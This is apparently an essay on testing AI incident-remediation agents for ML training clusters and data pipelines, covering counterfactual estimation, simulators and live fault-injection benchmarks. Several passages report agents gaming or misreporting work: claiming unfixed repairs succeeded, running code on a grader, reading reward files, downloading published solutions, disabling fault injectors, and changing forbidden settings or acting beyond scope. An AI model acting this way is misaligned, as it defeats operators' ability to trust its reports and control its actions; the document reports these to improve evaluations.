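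Li and colleagues had a mild version of this problem, because unlogged business rules sometimes forced a story onto the page during live tests. On a given day, the rules changed each algorithm's click rate by roughly the same factor, so the researchers could still compare algorithms. An operator has no reason to expect engineers' unrecorded hunches to affect the results of different actions so evenly.

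The way engineers classify incidents can also bias the record. If they file a stall under "faulty node" because draining a node fixed it, the category depends on the outcome. Hangs that draining fixed would be counted as faulty nodes, making draining look more effective for that group. Operators need to classify incidents by evidence that does not depend on the repair, such as a later hardware test run whether or not the drain worked.

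Finally, an operator has to know the probability of each choice. Lecuyer and colleagues infer the probabilities by reading the system's code or by fitting a model to its logs. Human responders have no code to read, so an operator must estimate how often they choose each action from counts, as in the example. The choices need not be deliberately random, as long as they do not depend on the situation. For example, if one engineer usually restarts and another usually drains, the on-call rota might provide some useful variation, provided both see the same mix of incidents. An operator could also randomise between two acceptable repairs in production, as Microsoft has done in Azure.

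### When one action reveals several outcomes

Some decisions also reveal what other choices would have done. When Lecuyer and colleagues collected their data, Azure waited ten minutes, the longest time allowed, before rebooting an unresponsive machine. If a machine came back after four minutes, the log showed that a six-minute limit would have avoided a reboot and a three-minute limit would not. A long wait reveals what would have happened under every shorter one, which *Sayer* (2021) calls implicit feedback. Calculating the total downtime still requires an estimate of how long a reboot takes.

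The researchers knew the outcome of every wait from one to nine minutes, so they could test the estimator. They hid all but one randomly chosen outcome for each incident, estimated how well a new waiting rule would perform, and compared the estimate with the result from the full data. With 3,500 incidents, the median error was 8%. The results persuaded the Azure team to use the new rules in production.

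An operator could do the same for hung training jobs. Waiting the full 30 minutes for a timeout shows whether a job would have resumed by itself after five or ten, so the operator can use the record to choose a shorter limit. The record can't be used this way to choose between repairs, because restarting a job doesn't show what draining would have done.

### Actions that change the next incident

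The estimator treats each decision as independent of the others. Lecuyer and colleagues show how badly this can fail with two web servers, one slower than the other, that both slow down as they receive more requests. They sent requests to the servers at random, then used the log to estimate the delay if every request went to the faster one. The estimate was 0.31 seconds, but the real delay was 0.70 because the faster server became overloaded. The delay under random routing had been only 0.44. No logged request showed the faster server carrying all the traffic, so reweighting individual requests could not reveal the problem.

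Always draining could exhaust the spare nodes in the same way. In the example, responders drained 80 nodes and the component would drain 200. If that means ten a day instead of four, and each node spends three days in repair, the average number out of service rises from 12 to 30. The 85% estimate comes from a period when far more spares were available, and once the spares run out, a job from a drained node has nowhere to restart.

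Repairs that take several steps are even harder to evaluate, because a record is useful only if the responder took the same steps. Suppose the component would take four actions, and responders had a 30% chance of choosing each one. Only about one incident in 123 would have a matching record, and that record would have to represent all 123. Few platforms have enough incidents to estimate anything this way, which is a serious obstacle to evaluating a component at L4, the level at which software handles long incidents by itself.

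### Replaying a recording under a new policy

Engineers often test new software by replaying recorded conditions and simulating only the part they want to change, a method called trace-driven simulation. *CausalSim* (Alomar, Hamadanian and colleagues, 2022) shows how the recording can mislead them. A video player downloads a film in short chunks and chooses the quality of each one. To test a new rule for choosing, engineers commonly replay the download speeds recorded under an old rule. This assumes that the choice of quality does not affect the speed. But low-quality chunks are smaller and may finish downloading before the connection reaches full speed, so a player that picks low quality records slower downloads.

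The resulting errors can reverse a decision. Alomar and colleagues used their own simulator to tune a streaming algorithm, then deployed it on Puffer, a service for live streaming experiments. A conventional simulator had predicted that the tuned version would stall 1.34 times as often as a rival, but in the live test it stalled 0.7 times as often.

CausalSim estimates the hidden conditions behind a recording, such as the true capacity of the network. It uses data from a trial that assigns algorithms at random, so the hidden conditions are alike on average in every group, and it learns from this data how actions affect the recorded values. In the simplest version, each action multiplies the effect of the hidden conditions by a constant. Suppose an operator assigned repairs at random, and recovery took an average of 20 minutes after a restart and 30 after a drain. The ratio is 1.5, so a job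 that took 10 minutes to recover after a restart would have taken about 15 after a drain. The full method uses neural networks to learn more complicated relationships. Its error in predicting stall rates was at most 28%, compared with 49% to 68% for the conventional simulator.

CausalSim needs data from a randomised trial, which an ordinary incident archive does not contain, so an operator could not apply it directly to one. It also requires that the action leave the hidden conditions unchanged. Alomar and colleagues give network routing as an example that violates this requirement, because a new route brings new network conditions. Many repairs would probably violate it too, since an engineer reboots a machine to clear the hidden bad state that caused a stall.

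### Generating the missing outcome

Testers can instead try to produce the missing outcome by calculating it in a simulator or by rebuilding the failed system and carrying out the repair there. An essay by an engineer at the cloud company Crusoe, *a world model for operations* (2026), argues for simulators. A well-run service might yield a couple of dozen useful incident reports a year, while a simulator can generate as many incidents as its users want. It also computes the true cause of each incident and the effect of every action, so people don't have to debate them afterwards.

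*AIReSim* (Pattabiraman, Patel and Lin, 2026) describes a simulator of large AI training clusters. Users enter failure rates, repair times, the number of spare machines and the chance that each kind of repair works. The simulator can help answer the question about spares that the inverse-propensity estimator does not address. In its example settings, a job that needs 4,096 servers has a working pool of 4,200 and can borrow from another 500, so it would be very unlikely to stall with an average of 30 machines out. With only 20 spares in all, it would often stall. But the simulator cannot show whether draining fixes a software hang, because the user supplies the success rate. It also treats repairs as independent and does not represent specific repair actions.

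A digital twin, a working copy of the affected system, can produce outcomes that nobody entered in advance. *Agentic Incident Response through Digital Twin-Enhanced Multiscale Planning* (2026) proposes building one from snapshots of the components of a system under cyberattack and testing recovery actions on the copy before using them on the original. *Hierarchical Agentic Incident Response with Digital-Twin-Validated Attack Inference* (2026) has a language model propose two recovery actions at each step and runs two simulated continuations of each. Two runs may expose an action that always fails, but they cannot reliably distinguish an action that works 90% of the time from one that works 70% of the time.

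If testers can restore the same faulty state repeatedly, they can also find out which part of a repair went wrong. *From Outcomes to Components* (2026) separates a repair's targets from the change it makes to them. The researchers test four combinations, taking the targets from either the AI model's repair or a reference repair, and the change from either one. Each test starts from the same fault in a traffic model or a database. The score is the damage removed relative to the reference repair, so 0 means no improvement, 1 matches the reference, and −1 means the repair added as much damage as the reference removed.

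On a training cluster, a component might pick ten nodes when only one is faulty, but merely restart the processes on them. If an engineer fixed only the choice of action, replacing the restart with the correct one, a drain, the component would become more dangerous because it would remove nine healthy machines. The restart had limited the harm from picking the wrong nodes, and a replay that marked both choices wrong would not show this.

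### What to validate first

A simulator can predict the result of an untried repair only as well as it models that repair, so an operator should first check it against repairs that people did try. The Crusoe engineer suggests using recorded incidents for this. In the running example, the simulator should reproduce the recovery rates for restarts and drains in both kinds of stall. A harder test is to build it without the ten drained hangs and then use it to predict their outcomes. Alomar and colleagues similarly left out all the data from one streaming algorithm and predicted its behaviour from data on the others. If nobody has ever drained a hang, the archive has no outcomes to check the prediction against, and someone has to drain one on a live test system.

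*A Lightweight, Open-Source Network Digital Twin Blueprint for IoT-Edge Environments* (2026) describes a procedure for comparing a copy of a system with the original. Testers choose what to measure and how much error to tolerate in each measurement, then run the same test on both systems at the same time. They decide beforehand which runs to exclude, log the exact commands, and compare the whole distribution of results. For a training cluster, the measurements could include the time to restart a job and the share of restarts that stall again. Comparing the whole distribution matters because a copy could match the average restart time without reproducing the occasional restart that takes an hour.

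The effects of repairs need the same scrutiny. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) describes moving network-defense agents into a realistic test network. The researchers had assumed that the agents' actions always succeed, but some failed and others had unintended side effects. They also found one problem only by comparing their agents with one that did nothing, which works very well when the attacker is inactive. A simulator for stalled jobs should therefore include drains that fail, and testers should run a do-nothing component through every scenario.

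Simulators that use a language model to generate the system's responses need extra care. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) reports that such simulators produce made-up details, contradictions and silent changes of state. A drained node might reappear as available ten steps later, and the remediation component would then get credit or blame for something it did not do.

A validated twin can also stop matching the real system, so *Reusing Model Validation Methods for the Continuous Validation of Digital Twins* (2025) proposes checking the match continuously. This matters especially for GPU clusters, where the Crusoe engineer says hardware and software change too quickly for a model to stay accurate. Developers can also fit a component too closely to one simulator. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) describes agents whose scores kept rising on a frozen simulator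 while their performance on held-out tests fell. An operator should therefore withhold some simulated scenarios and some recorded incidents from the developers.

Even a simulator that passes these checks covers only failures that somebody understood well enough to model. The Crusoe engineer gives the 2017 outage of Amazon's S3 storage service as an example. A simulator built from known procedures could have modeled the removal of some servers, but not the undocumented dependency through which a mistyped command caused other subsystems to fail. The engineer adds that robotics researchers have measured how well skills learned in simulation transfer to the real world, but nobody has published comparable figures for operations.

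## Injecting failures into live test systems

The archive in the running example holds only ten hangs in which the node was drained. On a live test system, testers can recreate a hang as often as they like, let the remediation component drain the node, and watch what happens to the job. However, the test system is smaller than the production cluster, and it has only the faults that someone chose to inject. The main published experiments use online shops, chat services and databases rather than training clusters. Training clusters need their own fault injectors, but the method is the same.

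### From a healthy system to a verdict

Each Incident-Arena trial, as Fu and colleagues describe it, starts on a newly rented server with a fresh Kubernetes cluster. The testers deploy one of three applications: a workplace chat service modelled on Slack, a business-management system or an online shop. A load generator then sends the application realistic traffic throughout the trial.

Before injecting any failures, the testers measure each healthy application's response times, error rate and share of requests that succeed, and set the pass limits from those measurements. They do this once, before any component runs, so nobody can adjust the limits to suit the results.

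Testers then introduce the fault by changing a configuration value before deployment, building a bug into one of the programs, or breaking something while the system is running. The AI component gets a short description of the problem and an hour to fix it. It can read metrics and logs but can change only certain parts of the system.

The testers stop the component when it reports that it has finished or when the hour runs out. They then wait for the next traffic cycle to begin and measure the service for 180 seconds. If the component were left running, it could keep a broken service going by restarting it every minute.

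Fu and colleagues also run two checks on every task. A scripted reference repair has to pass, because if it failed, a good component might fail too. They also test a component that does nothing, which has to fail, since a pass might mean the fault had cleared by itself.

Testers also need a rule for when to retry a failed trial. *InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a set of 12 infrastructure tasks, retries a trial if the environment fails to start. Once the agent has begun work, *InfraBench* grades whatever state it leaves behind, so an agent that cuts off its own network access does not get a second attempt.

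### Planting a fault instead of a symptom

Engineers often inject failures with chaos-engineering tools, which can kill programs, drop network packets or slow processors. Suppose testers use one to slow a GPU node's network for ten minutes, and this stalls a training job. When the tool stops, the network recovers and the job continues. An AI remediation component that did nothing, or rolled back an unrelated pipeline, would appear to have fixed the stall.

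If the failure-injection tool is left running, the system itself has no defect to repair. *SREGym* argues that the only valid remedy is then to switch off the tool, which operators don't want the remediation AI to learn. It reports that 6 of the 36 scenarios in ITBench, an earlier benchmark of live repairs, work this way.

A planted fault stays until someone repairs it. In one SREGym problem, the testers delete the setting that tells a shop's front end where to find the shopping-cart service. Every program keeps running, but requests to the cart fail. Codex examined the failing requests, found the missing setting and restored it. Stratus, an agent built for operations work, instead changed another service's low memory limit, which left the cart broken.

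The distinction is less clear than this example suggests. Moving a job off a node with a slow network is a sensible repair whether a testing tool or a damaged cable is slowing the network. SREGym itself kills programs and overloads hardware in some problems. It is more useful for testers to check whether the right action produces a better result than waiting. They can do this by running a do-nothing component alongside the reference repair.

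Testers can also base the faults they inject on real incidents. *DiagDBench* (2026) describes a benchmark of 454 database problems, with faults drawn from manuals and from companies' online diagnosis records. An operator could similarly choose faults from its incident archive, such as last month's stalled jobs, and recreate them on a test system where the component can act.

### What counts as a repair

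Suppose a feature pipeline runs late because someone cut its limit on database connections from 50 to 5. Tasks queue for a connection. Restarting the pipeline clears the queue, so data flows normally for a few minutes before the queue builds again.

According to Fu and colleagues, AIOpsLab passes a repair if every service is up afterwards, and ITBench passes it if the alert clears. A restart would satisfy both checks. *SREGym* cites earlier work in which a tool that just kept restarting programs was credited with solving 8 of 18 ITBench repair problems. The fault injector lost track of each program after its restart, so the alert cleared.

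SREGym's oracle checks whether the injected fault is gone and whether the system is healthy, including whether users' requests succeed. It would reject the restart as a repair, because the limit is still 5. But if a component raised the limit to 50 in the running program without saving the change, the oracle could pass the repair, since its description includes no later restart. Incident-Arena restarts the affected service or triggers the fault again, which would bring back the old limit and expose the problem.

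| Repair | AIOpsLab: services are up | ITBench: alert clears | SREGym: fault gone, system healthy | Incident-Arena: repair also lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restart the pipeline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Raise the limit in the running program only | Pass | Pass | Probably pass | Fail |
| Raise the limit and save it | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |

Incident-Arena requires a repair to pass two gates. The outcome gate checks whether the service stays within its healthy limits under fresh traffic. The safety gate checks that the repair lasts, that protected data is intact and that the component changed only what it was allowed to. For example, deleting everything in the pipeline's queue might restore the pipeline's speed, but the safety gate would detect the lost work.

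Fu and colleagues also tested whether an agent could pass by reporting a repair that had not worked. They built a version of one task in which an outside process restored the fault about once a second, so no repair could last. In 11 of 17 trials, the agent reported that it had resolved the fault. Each time, its test write had happened to succeed just before the fault returned. The outcome checks marked all 11 trials as failures, but an operator who relied on the agent's own report would have accepted the repairs.

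### Background noise and failures that feed themselves

SREGym, released in May 2026, contains 90 problems with faults in applications, Kubernetes, operating systems and hardware. It can also add ambient noise, which consists of small disturbances that are unrelated to the fault and clear up by themselves. The published experiment ran two kinds of noise, such as an unrelated program restarting or a few network packets being lost, for two minutes out of every five.

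The researchers tested four combinations of agent and model, with and without noise, running each problem three times. The agents diagnosed between 38.9% and 72.6% of failures correctly and repaired between 57.3% and 78.5%. They did both in the same run 30.4% to 60.7% of the time. The lowest repair rate, 57.3%, is doubtful because the paper's breakdown by problem type implies about 42% for the same agent.

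Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the diagnoses by answering nine yes-or-no questions about whether each one named the right component, defect and extent of the damage. A diagnosis needed seven yes answers to pass. The grader agreed with a human expert on 95 of 100 sampled diagnoses, which is an important check because the same model powered two of the four agents.

Noise lowered the diagnosis rate for every agent, by ten or more percentage points for three of them. It had less effect on repairs, except for Stratus with Sonnet 4.6, whose repair rate fell by 13 points. Agents tended to treat the first plausible anomaly as the cause. On a cluster with thousands of GPUs, some machine is usually reporting a minor error, so a component tested only on a quiet system might drain the wrong node.

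SREGym also includes metastable failures, which are overloads that sustain themselves after their trigger has gone. In one, the testers configure a hotel-booking application to give up on a request after 50 milliseconds and retry it up to 30 times. They send 3,000 requests a second, then briefly overload the processors. Replies slow down, requests time out, and the retries add load. If every request used all its retries, the servers would face 3,000 × 31 = 93,000 attempts a second. The retries keep replies slow even after the processors have recovered.

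Each of these problems combines a visible misconfiguration, such as the retry setting, with a hidden limit on processing power or memory that leaves the system vulnerable. The limit causes no error message, so an agent has to look for it. No agent identified both parts, but some restored the service by correcting the visible setting and restarting the affected programs, which cleared the accumulated traffic.

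A training cluster could fail in the same way if thousands of processes tried to load a checkpoint from slow storage, timed out and retried. Restarting the job without fixing the retries could send a second wave of requests to the same storage. A test that ends as soon as the processes are running would miss the second wave.

Agents did even worse when the testers made a disk return occasional read errors. In nine runs without noise, no diagnosis scored above 0.22 out of 1. The agents blamed the application or its network connections, and none suggested examining the disk. A hardware fault often shows up first as an error in the software running on it, so this result is worrying for an operator who wants a component to find faulty GPUs.

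On the 13 problems of kinds that SREGym introduced, the three stronger agents both diagnosed and repaired the failure in only 15.4% to 28.2% of runs without noise, compared with 57.8% to 63.7% on problems taken from AIOpsLab and ITBench. The figures for new problems are rough, since each agent had only 39 runs. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, scored higher with noise (48.7%) than without it (28.2%). But the gap between old and new problems is large enough to show that success on familiar application faults is weak evidence of success on unfamiliar ones.

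### Repairing a failure after a wrong diagnosis

It may seem odd that agents repaired more failures than they diagnosed. Codex's results with noise show how this happens. It diagnosed 59.3% of failures correctly and repaired 77.3% of those. It also repaired 43.1% of the failures it had misdiagnosed:

0.593 × 0.773 + 0.407 × 0.431 = 0.458 + 0.175 = 0.634

The total is close to its reported repair rate of 64.0%. More than a quarter of its successful repairs followed a wrong diagnosis.

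Some actions, such as a restart, can clear several kinds of failure even when the agent doesn't know the cause. Agents could also see that the system was still broken and try something else. Without noise, Stratus with Sonnet 4.6 averaged 3.82 repair attempts after a wrong diagnosis and 1.88 after a correct one.

Repeated attempts do little harm on a test system, but in production a component that needs four attempts to fix a stalled job might drain three healthy nodes first. An oracle that checks only the final state would give it the same score as a component that drained the right node immediately. Testers should therefore record every action and account for the harm the failed ones would cause in production.

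Agents seem to have more trouble repairing databases. *DBA-Bench* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 106 live problems in the PostgreSQL database system. Across 848 automated runs, the agents diagnosed 32.7% of the faults but achieved the required recovery in only 19.6%. A database keeps its data and many of its settings through a restart, which may be one reason generic repairs helped less. An operator should not assume that a component can make up for poor diagnosis by trying again.

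### Correct fixes that still fail

Incident-Arena, published in October 2026, shows what can go wrong after a component has found the right repair. Fu and colleagues ran ten models on 20 tasks, with three attempts at every available level of reasoning effort, for a total of 3,000 trials.

The paper gives the best configuration's pass rate as 64.3% in its abstract, 65% in its conclusion and 60.0% in a figure. The conclusion and the figure both identify that configuration as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at its second-highest effort setting. With 60 trials per configuration, the difference between 60% and 65% is three trials. Averaged over all effort settings, Astra passed 59.0%, with a 95% confidence interval of 43% to 74%. Its estimated chance of passing the same task three times in a row was 41%, which is more relevant to an operator who wants to leave the component unattended.

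For each task, the researchers listed the actions in the reference repair. The agent carried out all of them in 1,638 of the 2,967 trials with usable records (55%), but only 966 of those 1,638 trials (59%) passed. When the agent did not complete the list, only 5.5% of trials passed.

Of the trials that failed despite a full fix, 340 failed only because the service had not recovered. Sometimes the agent declared success while a queue was still draining. More often, it had not cleaned up damage left by the fault, such as duplicate records. The scripted reference repair passes every task, so the timing and order of the actions probably matter too.

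Another 329 of these trials failed a safety check, mostly because the agent undid its own successful fix. In 145 cases, it moved a maintenance job from one unsafe time to another. In 38, it fixed a connection limit and then raised it above the permitted maximum. The exact split between the two gates is uncertain because a separate table appears to show that only 246 trials in the whole experiment failed the outcome gate alone.

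The researchers also classified every failure. The classes below overlap, so one failed trial can appear in several rows.

| What went wrong | Failed trials |
|---|---|
| A planted fault or the damage it caused remained | 809 |
| The repair did not survive a restart or the next trigger | 782 |
| The agent declared success while the service was still outside its limits | 756 |
| The agent changed a setting it was not permitted to change | 448 |
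| The agent ran out of time or steps before declaring success | 317 |

These counts come from 1,948 failures, although the paper's pass rates imply 1,861. The difference is too small to change the general pattern.

Tasks with several faults were especially likely to mislead the agents. On the 12 such tasks, agents carried out only part of the reference repair in 595 trials. They declared the task complete in 549 of those trials but passed only 15.

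Agents passed 71.7% of trials when they declared success within two minutes of the last correct action, but only 18.6% when they took ten minutes or more. Fu and colleagues compared agents on the same tasks and found this pattern on 11 of 12, so differences in difficulty do not explain all of it. This does not prove that waiting causes failure, because some agents may have kept working when they could see that the service was still unhealthy. It is sensible to check the service under load and avoid making further changes without a reason.

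More reasoning helped little. Among the eight models with five effort settings, the pass rate rose from 39.2% at the lowest setting to 43.8% at the highest, while the average cost per trial rose from $1.46 to $3.38. The 95% interval for the improvement ran from a loss of 4.8 points to a gain of 13.8. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, which has six settings, improved more, from 23% of trials passed at its lowest setting to 42% at its highest. An operator should measure the effect for its own component before paying for more reasoning.

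Models with similar overall scores also performed very differently on individual tasks. Astra passed 59% of all trials and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 passed 54%. But on a task with three separate faults, Opus 5.5 passed 87% and Astra passed none. On a task with a fault in the service that puts messages in order, Astra passed 93% and Opus 5.5 passed 27%. Each model had only 15 trials on each of these two tasks.

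### Repairs that do too much

A remediation component can restore the service and still cause harm. In DBA-Bench, 19.6% of automated runs achieved the required recovery, but only 12.4% did so without breaking a safety constraint. If the benchmark counts every safe repair as a recovery, more than a third of the recoveries were unsafe. Human database administrators safely repaired 93.4% of the problems, so the tasks were solvable, but the best automated system safely repaired only 17.9%. The gap may have narrowed since then, because the automated systems included agents built on GPT-5.5, which is no longer OpenAI's strongest model.

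Gao and colleagues ran 18 combinations of agent and model on their 12 tasks and examined what the agents left behind after a repair. The agents passed 91.5% of checks on whether the system worked, 80.9% of checks on whether the repair would last, and 38.9% of checks on whether they had cleaned up. Each set of checks covered a different mix of tasks, so the declining rates do not track one group of repairs. The cleanup checks came from only two tasks, and agents did especially badly on one of them. In almost every trial of that task, the incident stayed marked as open, even after the strongest attempts had restored the service.

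An agent can do damage even while looking for the cause of a failure. In one task, the agent had to recover a database from its write-ahead log, a file of recent changes not yet merged into the main database file. Opening the database could make it process the log and discard the evidence needed for recovery. Thirteen of the 18 combinations made this kind of mistake at least once. Testers should therefore not assume that a command is safe just because the agent ran it to investigate.

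Similarly, restarting a hung training job erases the record of what each process was doing. If the restart fails, an engineer has less evidence for finding the fault. A test could require the component to save that record first.

A component may also act on the wrong target. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave five combinations of coding agent and model deliberately vague instructions for 69 kinds of operations task. They varied how clearly the instructions stated the action, the target and the possible consequences, while keeping the system and the correct action the same. The agents ran without human approval, using some real tools and simulated versions of larger services such as Kubernetes.

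The agents acted on the wrong target or did more than the user intended in 27.0% to 46.3% of all runs. The paper's abstract gives a higher range, 55.8% to 67.8%, because it counts only runs in which the agent acted. OpenCode with the DeepSeek-v4 model had the lowest rate by that measure, but the highest rate across all runs because it acted so often.

Unclear targets caused the most errors. Among runs in which agents acted, 67.9% were fully correct when the instruction named the exact target, compared with only 8.6% when the target was vaguest. Agents were barely more cautious when a mistake could affect a shared production system. They acted in 64.0% of those runs, compared with 65.5% of runs where the consequences were limited.

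Suppose an engineer's alert says to "drain the bad node" while three nodes are reporting errors. A careful remediation component would investigate further or ask which node the engineer meant. Testers could inject the same fault several times, with alerts that name the node, name only the job, or report only that training is slow. The component might drain the right node when the alert names it and guess when it doesn't.

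The agents were most likely to exceed their intended scope when changing live systems, at rates of 59.8% for deployment and traffic control and 77.2% for infrastructure, capacity and monitoring. Ji and colleagues treat the second figure as a trend rather than a precise estimate because it comes from few tasks. These systems share controls, so a change intended for one service can affect many others. Changes to the scheduler that assigns jobs to GPU nodes carry the same risk.

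### When nothing needs repair

Most live benchmarks cannot detect a component that intervenes too readily, because every task contains a fault. In Incident-Arena, doing nothing fails every task by design. This is a useful check on each task, but it means no component is scored on whether it leaves a healthy system alone.

For example, suppose a component receives 1,000 alerts about stalled jobs, and 700 of the jobs are only pausing and will resume by themselves. If the component drains a node in 20% of those 700 cases, it takes 140 healthy machines out of service. A test with only real faults would not reveal any of these mistakes.

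None of the live benchmarks that Fu and colleagues compared fully tests for this. AIOpsLab comes closest, with two problems in which nothing is wrong, but it grades only whether the agent detects an incident. DBA-Bench includes ten scenarios with misleading alerts, but each also contains a fault. In SREGym, noise always accompanies a fault that needs repair.

Testers could use SREGym's noise injector as a no-fault control by running the noise by itself, triggering an alert and checking whether the component leaves the system unchanged. They should run enough of these controls to estimate the rate of needless repairs, since a component that drains a healthy node once in 20 false alarms would probably pass two or three of them.

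### Keeping the test contained

A component that can repair a test system can also damage anything connected to that system. In July 2026, Anadolu Agency reported Anthropic's disclosure that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured security tests. Operators must therefore design tests to be isolated and verify that they are.

Incident-Arena gives the agent internet access only through a proxy, which blocks requests to all but a short list of destinations. Before the agent starts, the proxy switches to a stricter list that allows only the language model's service and sites that supply software packages. The network also blocks address lookups for other outside sites. These restrictions prevent the agent from downloading the application's original code, but it can still reach outside the test environment through the package sites.

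Testers could verify the isolation before each trial by trying to reach forbidden addresses from the agent's environment and confirming that every attempt fails. They should also check that the environment contains no passwords or access keys that work on the production platform. A test cluster that shares storage with production could lose real checkpoints even if it has no internet connection.

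The grader also needs protection. An early version of Incident-Arena left out some of the instructions for submitting an answer, and Claude Opus 5 responded by finding a way to run its own code on the machine that graded the task. In InfraBench, one configuration ran the grading script and read the reward files, and another twice downloaded the published solution. Gao and colleagues kept these scores but disclosed the behaviour.

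SREGym hides its fault injector from the agent, whereas AIOpsLab and ITBench run theirs where an agent can find it. An agent that switches off the injector may restore the service without repairing anything. Hiding the injector also removes some clues that a model could use to recognise a test. Testers should still read the record of each agent's actions, because the final state of the system may not show how the agent reached it.

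## Injecting failures into data pipelines and training clusters

In Incident-Arena, testers judge a repair by measuring the service for 180 seconds under fresh traffic. That suits an online shop, where a bad repair soon causes failed requests. On a machine-learning platform, a bad repair can pass the same check because the damage may appear hours or days later. For example, if a remediation component writes wrong values into a feature table, every request may still succeed, and the first sign of trouble may be worse predictions from the model trained that night.

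### Failures that raise no error

A training job can lose a lot of computing time without reporting a fault. *ARGUS* (Zhou, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a job on 4,096 GPUs in which many steps took more than twice as long as they should have. The slowdowns wasted about 23,758 GPU-hours, or 7% of the job's computing time, which is as much as stopping the whole job for nearly six hours. The paper also describes slow GPUs that looked like network problems, because the other GPUs spent the extra time waiting to exchange data. A component that acted on this symptom could spend hours repairing a healthy network.

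Bad predictions can be equally hard to notice. If a model predicts which purchases customers will return, it may take weeks to find out whether it was right. Shankar and a co-author, who propose a monitoring system for deployed models, point out that silent failures can begin in any part of the pipeline. According to *ML Outage Fable* (Underwood, 2021), model quality is so hard to monitor that many incidents are first discovered in public.

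Restarting a failed job can also cause damage. Fontaine, in *Fast, fault-tolerant PyTorch training on AI Runtime*, warns that saving the model's state without the data pipeline's state can silently corrupt the training data when a job resumes. Suppose a job stops after reading 60% of its data. A restart might restore the right model but read from the first record again, so the model would train on the early records twice. A restart also discards any work done since the last checkpoint, which is 8,192 GPU-hours on 4,096 GPUs if the checkpoint is two hours old.

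### Eight faults to inject

Each fault in this table needs a check that runs after the first symptom has gone.

| Fault | How to inject it | First visible symptom | Correct action | Delayed check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Killed worker | Kill one training process | The other workers wait, then time out | Restart from a checkpoint; drain the node only if it fails a hardware test | Training error and position in the data match an undisturbed run |
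| Communication hang | Pause one process just before it exchanges data | Progress stops, with no error until the timeout | Record what each process was doing, then restart | The job gets past the step where it hung |
| Slow GPU | Add a delay before every exchange, or limit the GPU's clock speed | Every step takes longer | Find and drain the slow node | Step times stay normal for several hours |
| Silent data corruption | Change some of the numbers one GPU produces | Often none; later, training error may jump | Drain the node and restart from a checkpoint saved before the corruption | A second machine gets the same results from the same steps |
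| Schema change | Rename a column, or switch prices from dollars to cents | A failed task for the new name; none for the new unit | Stop publishing the data, correct the conversion, recompute the features | Feature values fall in their usual range |
| Missing or duplicated partition | Withhold one day's data, or deliver it twice | A late-data alert if it is missing; none if it is duplicated | Wait for missing data; replace the day's rows instead of adding to them | Every source record appears once in the next training set |
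| Stale features | Stop updates to the online feature store only | None, unless something monitors the data's age | Restart the updates and fill the gap | The online and offline stores agree on a sample of records |
| Bad model version | Release a model trained on scrambled answers | Requests succeed but predictions get worse | Return to the previous model and hold back the next release | Predictions match real outcomes as those arrive |

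The same kind of fault can be easy or hard to detect. Renaming a column usually makes a task fail, while changing prices from dollars to cents lets every task finish with values a hundred times too large. Testers should inject both versions, or the component may learn to handle only the schema changes that crash a task.

Restoring an earlier model is a common response to a bad release. Engineers interviewed for *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022) kept deployments reliable with model rollbacks, on-call rotations and rules that block incorrect outputs. But if a schema change put wrong prices in the training data, a rollback helps only until the next scheduled training run, which will read the same prices and produce another bad model.

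Testers can sometimes avoid waiting days for the delayed check by running the pipeline twice on the same source data, once with the fault and the component's repair and once undisturbed, and comparing the resulting tables row by row. Models need a looser comparison because two healthy training runs rarely produce identical results. Testers can train several models on the undisturbed data and check whether the results of the model trained on the repaired data fall within their range.

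### A late partition

Suppose a pipeline adds each day's purchases, normally a million rows, to a feature table, and a model trains every night on the last 30 days. The purchases for 6 October should arrive at 2 a.m. on 7 October. To inject the fault, testers hold back that day's partition, the file containing its rows, until 4:10 a.m.

The scheduled job starts at 2:00 and waits for the file. At 4:00, an alert reports that the day's features are missing. The component finds that the job has made no progress for two hours and starts a second copy. When the file arrives, both copies read it and add its rows to the table. The table now has two million rows for that day, half of them duplicates, but the features are present, so the alert clears and the component reports success.

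That night's training set contains 31 million rows instead of 30 million. Every purchase from 6 October appears twice, so that day's share of the data rises from 3.3% to 6.5%. If the pipeline also counts each customer's purchases over the past month, the count is too high for anyone who bought something that day.

| Check | Result after the repair |
|---|---|
| The second job finished without an error | Pass |
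| The alert cleared | Pass |
| The table contains features for 6 October | Pass |
| The new model scores well on a random sample of held-back rows | Probably pass |
| The day has its usual number of rows | Fail |
| Every purchase number appears exactly once | Fail |
| Running the job again leaves the table unchanged | Fail |

The model's score might even improve. If the team holds back a random tenth of the rows for testing, each held-back purchase from 6 October has a 90% chance of having its duplicate in the training data, in which case the model has already been trained on the answer.

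The row count can mislead as well. If half the file's rows had been missing, two copies would have added up to the usual million rows. Checking for repeated purchase numbers would expose the duplicates but not the missing half. The most reliable check compares the purchase numbers in the table with those in the original sales records and requires each to appear exactly once.

This check has to run before nightly training starts. Once the model has been trained on the duplicated rows, deleting them corrects the table but not the model, and the operator has to retrain it.

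The correct action was to wait, or to cancel the first copy before starting another. The pipeline's designers could also have made the job idempotent, meaning that running it twice has the same effect as running it once. For example, the job could replace the day's rows instead of adding to them.

Testers should also run a version in which the file arrived on time but the first job crashed. The alert is identical, but the correct response is now to rerun the job. A component that always waits would pass the first version and fail this one.

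### Killing and slowing workers

Killing a worker process is easy to do and to repeat. In *FAILBENCH*, Aljbab and Barrak (2026) killed processes in training jobs that ran on eight GPUs. They studied seven ways of dividing a job among workers, one of which had two versions, for a total of eight configurations. They also studied eight ways of protecting a job, such as saving checkpoints to disk or copying the model's state into another machine's memory. Without protection, six of the eight configurations stopped completely when one worker died.

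In those six cases, the surviving workers took about ten minutes to report the failure, because PyTorch, the software running the job, waits 600 seconds by default. When the researchers set this limit to 30 seconds in the program, detection took 30.01 seconds. Changing a similarly named environment variable, `NCCL_TIMEOUT`, had no effect. A remediation component could therefore change the variable, confirm that it held the new value, and report a fix that did nothing. Testers would have to kill another worker to learn whether detection was any faster.

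One design kept running after a worker died because each worker averages its model with two neighbours instead of with every other worker. Total throughput rose by 17.9% after the failure, apparently because the dead worker's neighbours had one fewer partner to wait for. But the model did not learn detectably faster. Its training error fell by an average of 0.130 in runs with a failure and 0.126 in runs without one. A test that measures health by throughput would therefore wrongly rate the failure as an improvement.

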